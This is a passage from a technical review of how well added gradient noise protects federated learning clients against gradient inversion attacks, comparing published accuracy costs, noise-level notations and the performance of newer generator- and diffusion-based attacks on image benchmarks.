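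Whether local steps help depends on when the client adds the noise. If it adds noise once per upload, ten local steps can produce an update nearly ten times as large as one step would, with the same amount of noise. Bhaskar and colleagues studied clients that add noise at every local step. They proved that, for a fixed number of passes through the data, clients should upload after every pass. In that design, uploading less often wouldn't reduce the noise the clients add and would delay the averaging that reduces it.

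### Does the cost really grow with the number of parameters?

The term σ²d/K makes large models look hopeless, but it assumes the worst about their curvature. For a quadratic loss the exact noise penalty is

(η²/2)(σ²/K) · tr(H)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures in d perpendicular directions, and its trace tr(H) is their sum. The one-step inequality replaces every curvature with the largest possible one, so tr(H) becomes Md.

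If 10,000 of the 11 million directions in a ResNet-18 have curvature M and the rest have M/1000, the trace is about 21,000M, some 500 times smaller than Md. At σ = 0.01, the noise from a single client has a squared length of 1,100, but it would do only as much harm as noise of squared length 2 would if every direction had curvature M. The cosine would still be 0.03, because it counts all directions equally. A low cosine therefore suggests that training may fail, but does not prove that it will.

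Chen and colleagues object that the M-smooth analysis treats the loss as curving upwards equally in every direction, whatever the data or the weights. The loss of a neural network can also curve downwards in some directions, and there the second-order approximation implies that noise lowers the expected loss. They note that minimising this approximation in those directions would lead to infinite noise.

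The proven results on how error depends on d, the number of weights, concern convex losses and differentially private training. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviews the worst case. If the weights must stay within a bounded region, the unavoidable error grows with √d, even for losses whose gradients span only a few directions.

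Without that restriction, the error can be independent of d. Ma, Marinov and Zhang (2022), in *Dimension Independent Generalization of DP-SGD for Overparameterized Smooth Convex Optimization*, proved a bound for smooth convex losses in which the trace of the Hessian replaces d. For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, the trace stays below a constant however many parameters the model has.

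Li and colleagues reached a similar result by assuming instead that gradients are small outside a few main directions. In a synthetic test, the error grew with d when all directions mattered equally and stayed almost constant when their importance declined quickly. They then fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of DistilRoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. It scored about 90% with privacy noise and 92% without. When they kept only the 100 strongest directions of each gradient but still added noise to all 7 million entries, the model did just as well, so most of the noise evidently fell in directions that hardly mattered.

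Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the gradients of convolutional networks also settle into a small subspace. Yet they note that many studies report large accuracy losses when ResNet image classifiers with 10 to over 20 million parameters are trained from scratch with differential privacy. Concentrated gradients are therefore probably not enough to keep the accuracy loss small. Pretrained models probably lose less accuracy partly because they start close to a good solution. The language model did about as well after 200 updates as after 2,000, whereas a network that starts from random weights needs many more steps, and each step adds noise.

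### Why a small cost turns into a large one

In tests on image benchmarks, accuracy often barely changes up to some noise level, then collapses within a further tenfold increase in noise. The analysis suggests several reasons.

Accuracy stays nearly flat at low noise levels partly because the gradients are already noisy. Ordinary training estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, so the estimate varies with the batch. In the theory presented in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026), the final loss depends on the sum of the sampling variance and the added variance, so added noise well below the sampling noise barely changes the loss. A little added noise could even act as a regulariser, which discourages the model from fitting quirks of the training data. Studies of ordinary training have found such an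 effect, but this theory doesn't establish one for noise added for privacy.

The share r then falls quickly because it depends on σ², dropping from 0.9 to 0.1 as σ rises ninefold, for any model. It reaches 0.5 at σ = ‖g‖√(K/d), which for a ResNet-18 gradient of length 1 is 0.0003 with one client and 0.003 with 100. A study that raises the variance in tenfold steps crosses most of this range in two steps.

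A fixed learning rate makes accuracy drop more steeply as noise increases. While the stall point is far below the gradient's starting length, noise raises the final loss only a little, and many predictions stay the same. Once the stall point exceeds the starting length, training may never make progress, and accuracy stays near chance.

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues trained logistic regression models on film reviews and on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, raising the noise while keeping all other settings fixed. At moderate noise levels, DP-SGD converged as fast as before, but to a loss that rose with the noise variance, and at high levels it diverged.

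Some of the collapse could be avoided by lowering the learning rate. In experiments on small convex models, when the learning rate was tuned separately for each noise level, the best rate was inversely proportional to the noise. DP-SGD did very badly under heavy noise when the candidate rates didn't go low enough, but it matched DP-SignSGD and DP-Adam once the range was widened. Those two methods rescale each entry of the noisy gradient, which limits how far a large random number can move a weight, and they never diverged as drastically as DP-SGD, even at a fixed learning rate. A benchmark that uses one learning rate for all noise levels can therefore overstate how much accuracy the noise removes, though deep image networks may behave differently from these small models.

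In deep networks the noise can also carry the weights out of the region where the local analysis applies. In a flat direction no gradient pushes a weight back, so the errors accumulate as a random walk, and after T rounds the typical drift per weight is ησ√(T/K). With η = 0.1, σ = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, this is 0.03 for one client and 0.003 for 100. The weights in the largest layers of a ResNet-18 typically start with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the drift is small with 100 clients but larger than the initial weights with one. After a drift that large, a direction that was flat at the start may no longer be flat.

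## What accuracy losses have been measured on image benchmarks?

Gaussian noise with σ near 0.01 lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by about 1 percentage point in one published study and 19 in another. Much of the gap seems to come from differences in model size and number of clients. Some of it comes from differences in training, which researchers don't always describe.

### The 2019 measurements

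Zhu and colleagues reported a model's accuracy at four noise levels, along with the results of their own gradient-matching attack. Without noise, the model classified 76.3% of test images correctly. At a variance of 10⁻⁴ (σ = 0.01), accuracy was 75.6% and the attack still recovered the image. At 10⁻³ (σ ≈ 0.03), accuracy was 73.3% and the attack produced a recognisable image with artefacts. At 10⁻² (σ = 0.1), the attack failed, but accuracy fell to 45.3%. At 10⁻¹ (σ ≈ 0.32), accuracy was at most 1%, no better than guessing among 100 classes. Laplacian noise at the same variances gave nearly identical accuracies of 75.6%, 73.4%, 46.2% and at most 1%.

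Zhu and colleagues write that the attack fails once the noise starts to affect accuracy. This understates the loss at σ = 0.1, where the model misclassified 55% of the test images, compared with 24% without noise.

Stopping the attack may not require losing the full 31 points of accuracy measured at σ = 0.1. Zhu and colleagues raised the variance in tenfold steps, so their results show only that the attack stops working somewhere between σ = 0.03, where accuracy fell by 3 points, and σ = 0.1. The loss at the lowest noise level that stops the attack could be anywhere from 3 to 31 points, and testing more levels in between could have narrowed that range. Zhu and colleagues also report a single accuracy for each level, with no spread between training runs, so the 0.7 points lost at σ = 0.01 may be partly chance.

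Peer review probably prompted Zhu and colleagues to publish the accuracies. One NeurIPS reviewer asked how leakage traded off against accuracy under the noise defence. Another asked for the models' accuracies under each defence, how the models were trained, and whether "CIFAR" meant CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The published version gives the accuracies and names CIFAR-100, but it leaves out the training details, including the network, number of workers, batch size, learning rate and number of steps. The attack experiments used an untrained ResNet-56, and Zhu and colleagues don't state whether they trained the same network to get 76.3%.

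Huang and colleagues write that a successful noise defence lowers accuracy by more than 30% on CIFAR-10 tasks. They cite Zhu and colleagues and a second paper, so they may have had other results in mind, but if they meant Zhu and colleagues' drop from 76.3% to 45.3%, they named the wrong dataset. Guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 gives an accuracy of about 10%, so Zhu and colleagues' score of at most 1% makes sense only with many more classes. Huang and colleagues did not measure the accuracy loss from noise themselves. They left the comparison with DP-SGD to future work because most DP-SGD implementations for photographs start from a pretrained model, while the other defences can train one from scratch.

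### Handwritten characters

In *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022) chose noise levels that would lower accuracy by about 1% and 4%, then measured how many images an attacker could still recover. They used FEMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. Their network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with roughly half a million parameters. Ten randomly chosen clients took part in each of 250 rounds and did not clip their gradients.

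| σ | Test accuracy | Images reconstructed | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.09% | 65.5% | 21.5 dB |
| 0.01 | 68.91% | 48.0% | 20.2 dB |
| 0.03 | 66.14% | 17.2% | 16.8 dB |

Each attacked client trained on 50 images for ten epochs in batches of 5, taking 100 local steps before it sent anything. The attacker recovered about 33 of a client's 50 images without noise, 24 at σ = 0.01 and 9 at σ = 0.03, so a client that accepted a 4-point loss in accuracy still exposed about one image in six. Dimitrov and colleagues did not test a noise level that stopped the attack, so full protection on this task would reduce accuracy by more than 4 points, but how much more is unknown.

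The reconstruction rate exaggerates how quickly the images got worse. Dimitrov and colleagues counted an image as reconstructed if its PSNR was above 20 dB, and the average without a defence was only 21.5 dB. An average drop of 1.3 dB at σ = 0.01 therefore removed more than a quarter of the successes. An image at 19 dB counts as safe under this rule, although a handwritten letter at that quality may well be legible.

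The attacker also knew the batch size, the number of epochs and how many images of each class the client held. When it had to estimate the class counts, its success rate without noise fell from 65.5% to 48.5%, so a less informed attacker would presumably have recovered fewer of the noisy images too. With one epoch instead of ten and the same batch size, the attack recovered only 42.3% of the undefended images. Dimitrov and colleagues think that repeated use of each image makes reconstruction easier.

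### ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10

Two later studies used a much larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Both found substantial accuracy losses at noise levels well below those Zhu and colleagues tested.

Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, studied leakage from federated unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, for instance when a user asks a company to delete a photo. The attacker is a server that stores the clients' updates from before and after the deletion. It subtracts one set from the other to estimate the gradient of the deleted image, then runs a cosine attack on the result.

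The test had ten clients, and a random half took part in each round. Each client trained for three local rounds. Without a defence, the model reached 84.10% accuracy.

| σ | Test accuracy | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80.64% | 3.5 points |
| 0.003 | 76.43% | 7.7 points |
| 0.005 | 72.33% | 11.8 points |
| 0.009 | 65.32% | 18.8 points |

Zhou and Zhu found that the reconstructions lost most of the deleted image's features once σ exceeded 0.003. They recommend 0.003 as the best compromise, though it lowers accuracy by 7.7 points. The attack was probably easier to disrupt than an ordinary gradient leakage attack because it subtracts two noisy quantities, which adds their noise together, while the signal is only one image's share of the updates.

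Above σ = 0.001, accuracy fell by about 2 points for every additional 0.001 of σ, without the sudden collapse that Zhu and colleagues saw. Pretraining may explain the difference. Zhou and Zhu first trained the model on 80% of the data and divided only the remaining 20% among the clients, so the experiment largely measures how much noise degrades a model that already works. A model that starts from random weights can fail to learn at all. Zhou and Zhu write in their introduction that they add noise during unlearning, but in describing the experiment they write that they add it during client training, so the number of noisy updates behind each accuracy is unclear.

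Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, trained with three clients, each of which took one step on a batch of 16 before sending its gradient. They replaced the usual activations with sigmoids, which make the network easier to attack. The learning rate started at 0.1 and decayed towards the end of training. The undefended model reached 91.21% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 87.09% with noise of σ = 0.001 and to 85.06% with σ = 0.004, losses of 4.1 and 6.2 points. The reported spread for each figure is below 0.3 points, so variation between runs does not explain either loss.

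They then ran five attacks against each model and measured the SSIM of the reconstructions:

| Attack | No noise | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' squared-distance attack | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Geiping and colleagues' cosine attack | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| iDLG, which first works out the label | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| CI-Net, which searches with an image-generating network | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
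| DGGI, which uses a diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

At σ = 0.001, noise lowered accuracy by 4 points but seriously weakened only the oldest attack, and CI-Net still returned nearly perfect copies. Quadrupling σ lowered accuracy by another 2 points and cut the average SSIM by more than half. In a second test, on chest X-rays, the larger σ gave much more protection with almost no further loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell from 91.19% to 85.15% at σ = 0.001 and then only to 84.99% at σ = 0.004, a difference well within the reported spread. The average SSIM over the five attacks fell from 0.48 to 0.41 and then to 0.12.

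It is odd that accuracy drops 4 to 6 points at the smaller σ but hardly changes when the noise variance grows sixteenfold. The decaying learning rate may explain why the accuracy loss grows so slowly, because small steps at the end of training let the model settle despite the noise. But it would not explain the initial drop.

Clipping could also explain the accuracies that Ren and Zhang report. They call the defence "DPSGD" but define it as the gradient plus Gaussian noise, and clipping appears only in their theorems. If their clients did clip gradients, that would have slowed training by a similar amount at both noise levels.

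Ren and Zhang also tracked the cosine similarity between the noisy and true gradients during training. Early on, the noisy runs behaved much like the undefended ones. As the true gradient shrank while the noise stayed the same size, the cosine similarity decreased and accuracy fell behind that of the undefended runs. This directly supports the theoretical argument that a fixed σ reduces accuracy mostly late in training.

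### Noise as a baseline for other defences

Many papers measure the noise defence only to show that a new defence beats it, and they report it in less detail. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective*, compared their method with Gaussian noise, Laplacian noise and gradient compression, which drops the smallest gradient entries. They spread MNIST and CIFAR-10 each over 100 devices, with 200 images from only two classes on each device. Ten devices took part in each round, and each made one pass over its data in batches of 32 with a learning rate of 0.01.

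Sun and colleagues plot accuracy against the attacker's mean squared error and mark the error above which a person can no longer recognise the image. The three baselines lost up to 6 points of accuracy to reach that threshold under Zhu and colleagues' attack, and up to 9 under the cosine attack. Each figure is the largest loss among the three baselines, so the loss from Gaussian noise may be smaller. Sun and colleagues' new method reached the threshold with no loss of accuracy.

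Even a 9-point loss is far less than the 31 points Zhu and colleagues lost at the first noise level that stopped their attack. The tasks in Sun's test have 10 classes instead of 100, and averaging over ten devices removes some of the noise. The learning rate is a tenth of the initial rate Ren and Zhang used, which greatly reduces the damage from each noisy step. Sun and colleagues tested the attacks on single images, but their devices trained in batches of 32, where less noise would have hidden each image. The accuracy loss they report for making an image unrecognisable is therefore probably too high for that batch size.

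Gao, Guo and colleagues (2020) were more critical of noise in *Privacy-preserving Collaborative Learning with Automatic Transformation Search*. They worked with ten participants on CIFAR-100 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They argued that noise cannot balance privacy and accuracy satisfactorily, because large noise damages the model and small noise still leaks information. They propose transforming the images before training instead. Like Sun and colleagues, they were promoting a competing method, and baselines rarely get as much tuning as the proposed method. Neither group mentions adjusting the learning rate to each noise level, which can recover some of the lost accuracy.

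### Variance or standard deviation?

Comparing these papers requires working out how each one defines its noise level. Zhu and colleagues give variances, but their table of accuracies labels the columns only with powers of ten. Sun and colleagues used the same range, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹, and called it σ, but they define σ as the variance of the noise. Their σ = 0.01 is therefore a standard deviation of 0.1.

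Most of the later studies give noise levels as standard deviations. Zhou and Zhu do so explicitly, and so does *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, which tested 0.01 and 0.1 but measured only the effect on the attack, not on accuracy. Dimitrov and colleagues write σ without defining it. Their levels, 0.01 and 0.03, match the standard deviations of the two weakest levels in the 2019 test. Their accuracy losses, 1.2 and 4.0 points, are also close to the 0.7 and 3.0 points measured in that test. This suggests that they meant standard deviations too.

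In Ren and Zhang's theorems, as is usual for DP-SGD, σ is a multiplier: the noise has standard deviation aσ, where a is the clipping threshold. With a threshold of 4, for example, σ = 0.001 would give a standard deviation of 0.004. Their main text defines the defence without a, so σ in their experiments is most naturally read as the standard deviation itself.

Reported levels of Laplacian noise can also be ambiguous, because the formula uses a scale b and the standard deviation is √2 times b. Dimitrov and colleagues report 65.94% accuracy for Laplacian noise at "σ = 0.02", slightly below the 66.14% for Gaussian noise at 0.03. If 0.02 is the standard deviation, Laplacian noise reduced accuracy more with less than half the variance, which conflicts with the near-identical results of Zhu and colleagues for the two noise types. If 0.02 is b, the standard deviation is 0.028 and the results are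 consistent with theirs.

None of these papers clearly mistakes the 2019 variances for standard deviations, but the notation makes the mistake easy. Someone who reads 10⁻² as a standard deviation will add noise with a variance of 10⁻⁴, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points in the 2019 test and did not stop the attack. Someone who reads Zhou and Zhu's recommended 0.003 as a variance will use a standard deviation of 0.055, about 18 times the recommended level.

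The 2019 accuracies leave some doubt about whether 10⁻⁴ was the variance of the noise or its standard deviation. If it was the variance, then σ = 0.01, and since a ResNet-56 has about 0.86 million parameters, one client's noise has a length of σ√d ≈ 9. That is about nine times the length of the gradient if the gradient's length is near 1, as in the earlier ResNet-18 example, yet accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Averaging over twenty or more workers could explain such a small loss, but so could a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴.

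The attack results suggest that the stated units are correct. In Meng and colleagues' later test on faces, at the same four variances, the reconstructions deteriorated much as Zhu and colleagues describe. The accuracies can't show whether the units are right without the number of workers and the model used to get the 76.3%.

### The results side by side

The table shows all noise levels converted to standard deviations and accuracy losses in percentage points. "Clients" means the number of clients whose updates the server averages in each round.

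| Study | Dataset | Model | Clients | Batch | σ | Accuracy cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | not stated | not stated | not stated | 0.01 | 0.7 | image recovered |
| | | | | | 0.03 | 3.0 | recovered with artefacts |
| | | | | | 0.1 | 31.0 | attack fails |
| | | | | | 0.32 | at least 75.3 | attack fails |
| Dimitrov and colleagues | FEMNIST | small convolutional network | 10 | 5 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 48.0% of images (65.5% without noise) |
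| | | | | | 0.03 | 4.0 | 17.2% of images |
| Zhou and Zhu | CIFAR-10 | pretrained ResNet-18 | 5 | not stated | 0.001 | 3.5 | some features visible |
| | | | | | 0.003 | 7.7 | recommended level |
| | | | | | 0.005 | 11.8 | most features lost |
| | | | | | 0.009 | 18.8 | most features lost |
| Ren and Zhang | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 with sigmoids | 3 | 16 | 0.001 | 4.1 | average SSIM 0.46 (0.55 without noise) |
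| | | | | | 0.004 | 6.2 | average SSIM 0.17 |
| Ren and Zhang | chest X-rays | ResNet-18 with sigmoids | 3 | 16 | 0.001 | 6.0 | average SSIM 0.41 (0.48 without noise) |
| | | | | | 0.004 | 6.2 | average SSIM 0.12 |
| Sun and colleagues | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | networks with 4 or 9 convolutional layers | 10 | 32 | 0.01–0.32 | up to 6 or 9, depending on the attack (worst of three baselines) | image unrecognisable |

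Rows from the same study and dataset can be compared directly, because only σ changes between them. The leakage column can't be compared across studies, because they measured leakage differently. Zhu and colleagues judged images by eye, as did Zhou and Zhu. Dimitrov and colleagues counted images above a PSNR threshold, and Ren and Zhang averaged SSIM over five attacks. The attacks also differ, as does the stage of training at which they took place. Zhu and colleagues attacked networks with random weights, as did Dimitrov and colleagues in their main experiments, while the accuracies are for fully trained models.

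Accuracy losses are easier to compare, but the same loss in percentage points can be a larger relative increase in errors for a more accurate model. Dimitrov's model lost 4.0 points at σ = 0.03, and Ren and Zhang's lost 4.1 at σ = 0.001. Without noise, the first model misclassified 30% of its test images, so noise raised its errors by about 13%. The second misclassified 9%, so noise raised its errors by almost half.

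The most comparable tests from different studies are Zhou and Zhu's and Ren and Zhang's on CIFAR-10, since both used a ResNet-18. At σ = 0.001, accuracy fell by 3.5 and 4.1 points respectively. At σ = 0.004, Ren and Zhang lost 6.2 points, while interpolating between Zhou and Zhu's figures for lower and higher noise levels gives a loss of nearly 10. The studies differ in pretraining, local training and learning-rate schedule, so the similar losses at the smaller σ may be a coincidence.

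Dimitrov's noise levels look wildly different from those two, yet the total noise that reached the model was similar. The averaged noise has length σ√(d/K). Dimitrov's network has about a twentieth as many parameters as a ResNet-18, and the server averaged ten clients instead of three or five. Sorted by the length of the averaged noise, the results line up much better:

| Study | σ | Length of averaged noise | Accuracy cost |
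|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Zhu | 0.001 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Ren and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Dimitrov and colleagues | 0.01 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Zhou and Zhu | 0.003 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Dimitrov and colleagues | 0.03 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Zhou and Zhu | 0.005 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| Ren and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Zhou and Zhu | 0.009 | 13 | 18.8 |

Noise of length 1.5 to 2.3 lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points, and noise of length 7 to 8 lowered it by 4 to 12. Losses still vary threefold at similar noise lengths, but they vary much more at a fixed σ. Near σ = 0.01, accuracy fell by 1.2 points for Dimitrov's small network and by 18.8 for Zhou and Zhu's ResNet-18, where the averaged noise was almost six times as long.

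The calculation is rough because it assumes that clients hold equal amounts of data and add noise once per round. Zhou and Zhu's clients trained for three local rounds, and if they added noise in each one, the true noise lengths are greater. Dimitrov's clients sent the result of 100 local steps, which may be much larger than a single gradient, so the same noise would have mattered less. This could be why their accuracy losses are the lowest at both noise lengths. The published tables don't list the length of the true gradient. Without it, readers can't tell whether the averaged noise left training with a strong signal or almost none.

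## Which attack should the noise be set against?

When researchers call a noise level safe, they mean that it stopped a particular attack under particular conditions. A better attack can make the same σ unsafe, and a much smaller σ might have stopped an attacker who knew less.

Gradient pruning, in which the client sets the smallest gradient entries to zero, shows how much a safe setting can change as attacks improve. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues found that pruning more than 70% of the entries made their reconstructions unrecognisable. Two years later, Huang and colleagues ran the cosine attack against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and could still recognise the images after pruning 90% of the entries. They estimated that stopping the attack might require pruning 99.9%. In their training runs, pruning 70% lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and pruning 99.9% lowered it by 9.8. By then, pruning 70% gave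 almost no protection, raising the average LPIPS on single images only from 0.19 to 0.22.

### Attackers who know less

Published attacks often give the attacker information that a real server would not have. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers entering a layer using the mean and variance of the current batch. Geiping and colleagues' code gives the attacker these statistics for the private batch, along with the correct labels. Huang and colleagues point out that clients need not send the statistics or the labels.

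They repeated the attack with only the averages over the whole training set, which clients do release at the end of training. Using these averages in place of the batch's own statistics gave poor copies. Estimating the batch's statistics during the search, with the averages as a guide, worked better. With this method, the copies of a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images lost some detail, but the copy of a single ImageNet photograph was unrecognisable. The attack also worked less well when the attacker didn't know the labels. The gradient shows which classes occur in a batch but not how many images each has, and any batch of more than ten CIFAR-10 images must repeat a class.

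On small images, withholding the statistics had a modest measured effect. With 32 images per batch and known labels, it raised the average LPIPS from 0.45 to 0.48 and that of the best copy from 0.18 to 0.29. Even so, it reduced the accuracy lost to the defence. To stop the fully informed attacker, Huang and colleagues combined pruning with InstaHide, which blends each image with others and flips the signs of random pixels, and lost about 7 points of accuracy. Without the statistics, InstaHide alone seemed to be enough, and it lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

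This reduction does not apply to networks without batch normalisation. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, removed batch normalisation layers from their test networks because earlier work had linked them to lower accuracy and privacy problems in federated learning.

Wang, Hugh and Li, in *More than Enough is Too Much* (2023), questioned the training conditions that the attacks assume. In practice a client takes many local steps and uses momentum, weight decay and a changing learning rate, so the server cannot recover a gradient by dividing the update by the learning rate. The published attack code also draws the starting weights uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, a much wider range than the default in PyTorch, the usual software library. Weights drawn from the wider range produce large gradients that carry more information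 about the input. When they switched to the default weights, the 2019 attack returned CIFAR-10 images full of noise, and on a pretrained network the images it reconstructed were hardly recognisable. Even with the wider range, the attack succeeded only from certain random starting points.

They then tested under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker, with wide weights, a single client, the first round of training and the best of ten attempts. The cosine attack reconstructed one CIFAR-10 image almost perfectly, with an SSIM of 0.99. On a batch of 16, the SSIM fell to 0.30 and only one image was recognisable. Two handwritten characters processed in two successive steps were reconstructed with an SSIM of 0.70, compared with 1.00 for one character alone.

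Heavy noise lowers accuracy under such conditions and adds little protection. Wang and colleagues trained with ten clients per round, each making five passes over its data in batches of 32. Laplacian noise with a variance of 0.1 cut the final accuracy to 91.5% of its undefended value on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and to 83.1% on CIFAR-10. The attacks they tested would probably have failed in those runs even without noise, so they designed a lighter defence called Outpost.

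But Wang and colleagues tested only two attacks, from 2019 and 2020. Yue and colleagues let each client make five local passes over 16 ImageNet photographs. The older cosine attack could not reconstruct the photographs at all, but their newer attack recovered pictures that looked much like the originals, and lowered the LPIPS distance from about 0.7 to 0.2. Their test was still easier for the attacker than real training, since they assumed that the attacker already knew the labels and had only 16 images to separate.

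Batching also hinders the most recent attacks. Without noise, Meng and colleagues' diffusion-based attack scored 41.1 dB on one face but only 12.1 dB on a batch of eight. A client may therefore need far less noise than the single-image tests suggest if all its batches are large, but its last batch may happen to contain only one photograph, which would not have that protection.

### What newer attackers bring

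Yue and colleagues changed two parts of the attack. The attacker searches for a smaller version of the image, which reduces the unknowns from 49,152 pixel values to 3,072. A network trained on public photographs to repair damaged pictures then cleans up the result. Neither change worked well alone.

They tested the attack on clients that clipped each example's gradient and added Gaussian noise, and measured the noise relative to the gradient. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, where the noise vector is about as long as the gradient, most of the structure of the photographs was still visible. At −20 dB, where the noise is ten times as long as the gradient, some structure was still visible, although accuracy had dropped severely. Their trade-off curve should be interpreted with some care because they measured leakage on ImageNet photographs and accuracy on CIFAR-10.

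An attacker can also use an image generator without any outside photographs. In *GRNN*, Ren, Deng and Xie (2022) train a new generator for every attack and adjust it until its pictures produce the client's gradient. The generator's structure favours coherent pictures over static, and a second branch of the network produces the label. They added noise with σ between 0.0001 and 0.1 to the gradients of LeNet, a small convolutional network. Single MNIST digits remained recoverable at σ = 0.1, and single CIFAR-100 images and faces at 0.01. With four images per batch, recovery worked only up to σ = 0.01 for the digits and 0.001 for the other two.

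The 2019 attack failed at every noise level in the same test, even at σ = 0.0001. This is hard to believe, since Zhu and colleagues recovered images at σ = 0.01, and Balunović and colleagues recovered them at σ = 0.1 using the same squared distance. Ren and colleagues may have run the older attack with unsuitable settings, which would exaggerate how much attacks have improved. Their PSNR values are also unusable. They list 38 dB for one reconstruction, but its reported MSE of 4,108 on the 0–255 pixel scale gives 12 dB by their own formula.

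Other attackers start from a generator already trained to produce realistic pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, trained one on 162,000 public face photographs and used a ready-made one for ImageNet. Their attacker also imitates the client's defence when comparing gradients, for instance by clipping the guessed gradient the same way. With σ = 0.1 on an untrained ResNet-18, the attack averaged 11.1 dB on faces, while four older attacks averaged between 1.9 and 3.1 dB. On ImageNet it averaged 5.7 dB, slightly above the cosine attack's 5.1 dB.

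These scores look too low for pixels on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The 2019 attack had an average MSE of 0.65 on faces, but uniform random static would average at most 0.33. Li and colleagues may have used a scale from −1 to 1, which would lower every score by 6 dB, so only the differences between attacks are informative.

The attack in *Gradient Diffusion* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) cleans the gradient instead of the image. The attacker trains a diffusion model, a network that removes noise step by step, on simulated gradients, then uses it to clean the client's gradient before running an ordinary attack. The noise in the paper's main denoising test was light. Before cleaning, the noisy gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true one, so the noise was about 13 to 21% as long as the gradient. Cleaning removed roughly 30% of the noise.

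They then reconstructed images at three settings of ε, the privacy parameter of differential privacy, where a smaller ε means more noise. The σ behind each ε depends on the clipping bound and on how much data the client has. On digits, cleaning the gradient first gave 17.9 dB at ε = 1, compared with 14.7 dB for GRNN, and the lead grew to 13 dB at ε = 10. On CIFAR-100, the two attacks differed by no more than 0.2 dB at both settings. Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of about 209% over earlier attacks, but much of that comes from including older methods that scored as little as 0.1 dB. A version of their model that also trained on noisy gradients did better, beating GRNN by up to 2.3 dB on CIFAR-100.

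None of these attackers changes the training procedure. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning*, consider a server that tampers with the training code its clients run, so that the model memorises their images while appearing to learn its normal task. They report recovering nearly all of 512 CIFAR-10 images in a single attack. Setting σ against such a server makes little sense, because the updates contain much more private information than ordinary gradients and a server that controls the clients' code could presumably switch off the noise as well. Clients would have to inspect the code first.

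### Better attacks gain less under heavy noise

The studies use different networks and images, so their results cannot be used to measure how much attacks have improved at a fixed σ. Meng and colleagues compared eight attacks directly by running them on face photographs and the same convolutional network, first without noise and then at σ = 0.1.

| Attack | Year | PSNR, no noise (dB) | PSNR, σ = 0.1 (dB) |
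|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' squared-distance attack | 2019 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Geiping and colleagues' cosine attack | 2020 | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| GradInversion | 2021 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| GIAS, with an image generator | 2021 | 13.4 | 12.1 |
| Li and colleagues' generator attack | 2022 | 17.5 | 13.9 |
| GIFD, with an image generator | 2023 | 20.1 | 13.7 |
| Earlier diffusion attack from Meng's group | 2024 | 29.4 | 11.7 |
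| Meng and colleagues' diffusion attack | 2025 | 41.1 | 15.0 |

The newest attack beats the 2022 one by 24 dB without noise but by only 1.1 dB at σ = 0.1, and even that lead may be overstated because the score is for the best image of each run. The smaller lead fits the behaviour of the Bayes-optimal attack, which relies mostly on the prior under heavy noise, so attackers who already have a good prior have little left to gain.

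Noise also changes the ranking of attacks. The 2024 diffusion attack comes second on clean gradients but fifth on noisy ones, behind two attacks it beat by 12 and 16 dB without noise. GIAS scored about the same as the 2019 attack on clean gradients but beat it by 5.5 dB at σ = 0.1. Someone who sets σ to stop the best attack on clean gradients can therefore choose the wrong attack. The noise has to be set against an attack that works well on noisy gradients and is tuned at the noise level under test.

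Strong noise still spoils most copies, including those from the vision transformers in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, but it usually greatly reduces accuracy. Better attacks weaken the defence most at low noise levels, where the model still trains well and the gradient still holds enough detail for them to extract.

### The private image or a plausible one?

An attacker with a powerful image generator can always produce a convincing picture, but under heavy noise that picture may depend little on the client's photograph. On this view, generator-based attacks make the leakage look worse than it is, and a client who raised σ in response would lose accuracy to protect against leakage that isn't real.

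The ImageNet results of Li and colleagues give the objection some support. Their attacker first reads the class label from the gradient, then searches a generator that draws only pictures of that class, so the right kind of object appears before the rest of the gradient is used. The attack scored 5.7 dB both at σ = 0.1 and, apparently, on undefended gradients. On faces, the corresponding scores were 11.1 and 11.5 dB. If adding that much noise barely changes the result, the attack must be using either only coarse information that survives the noise or very little of the gradient.

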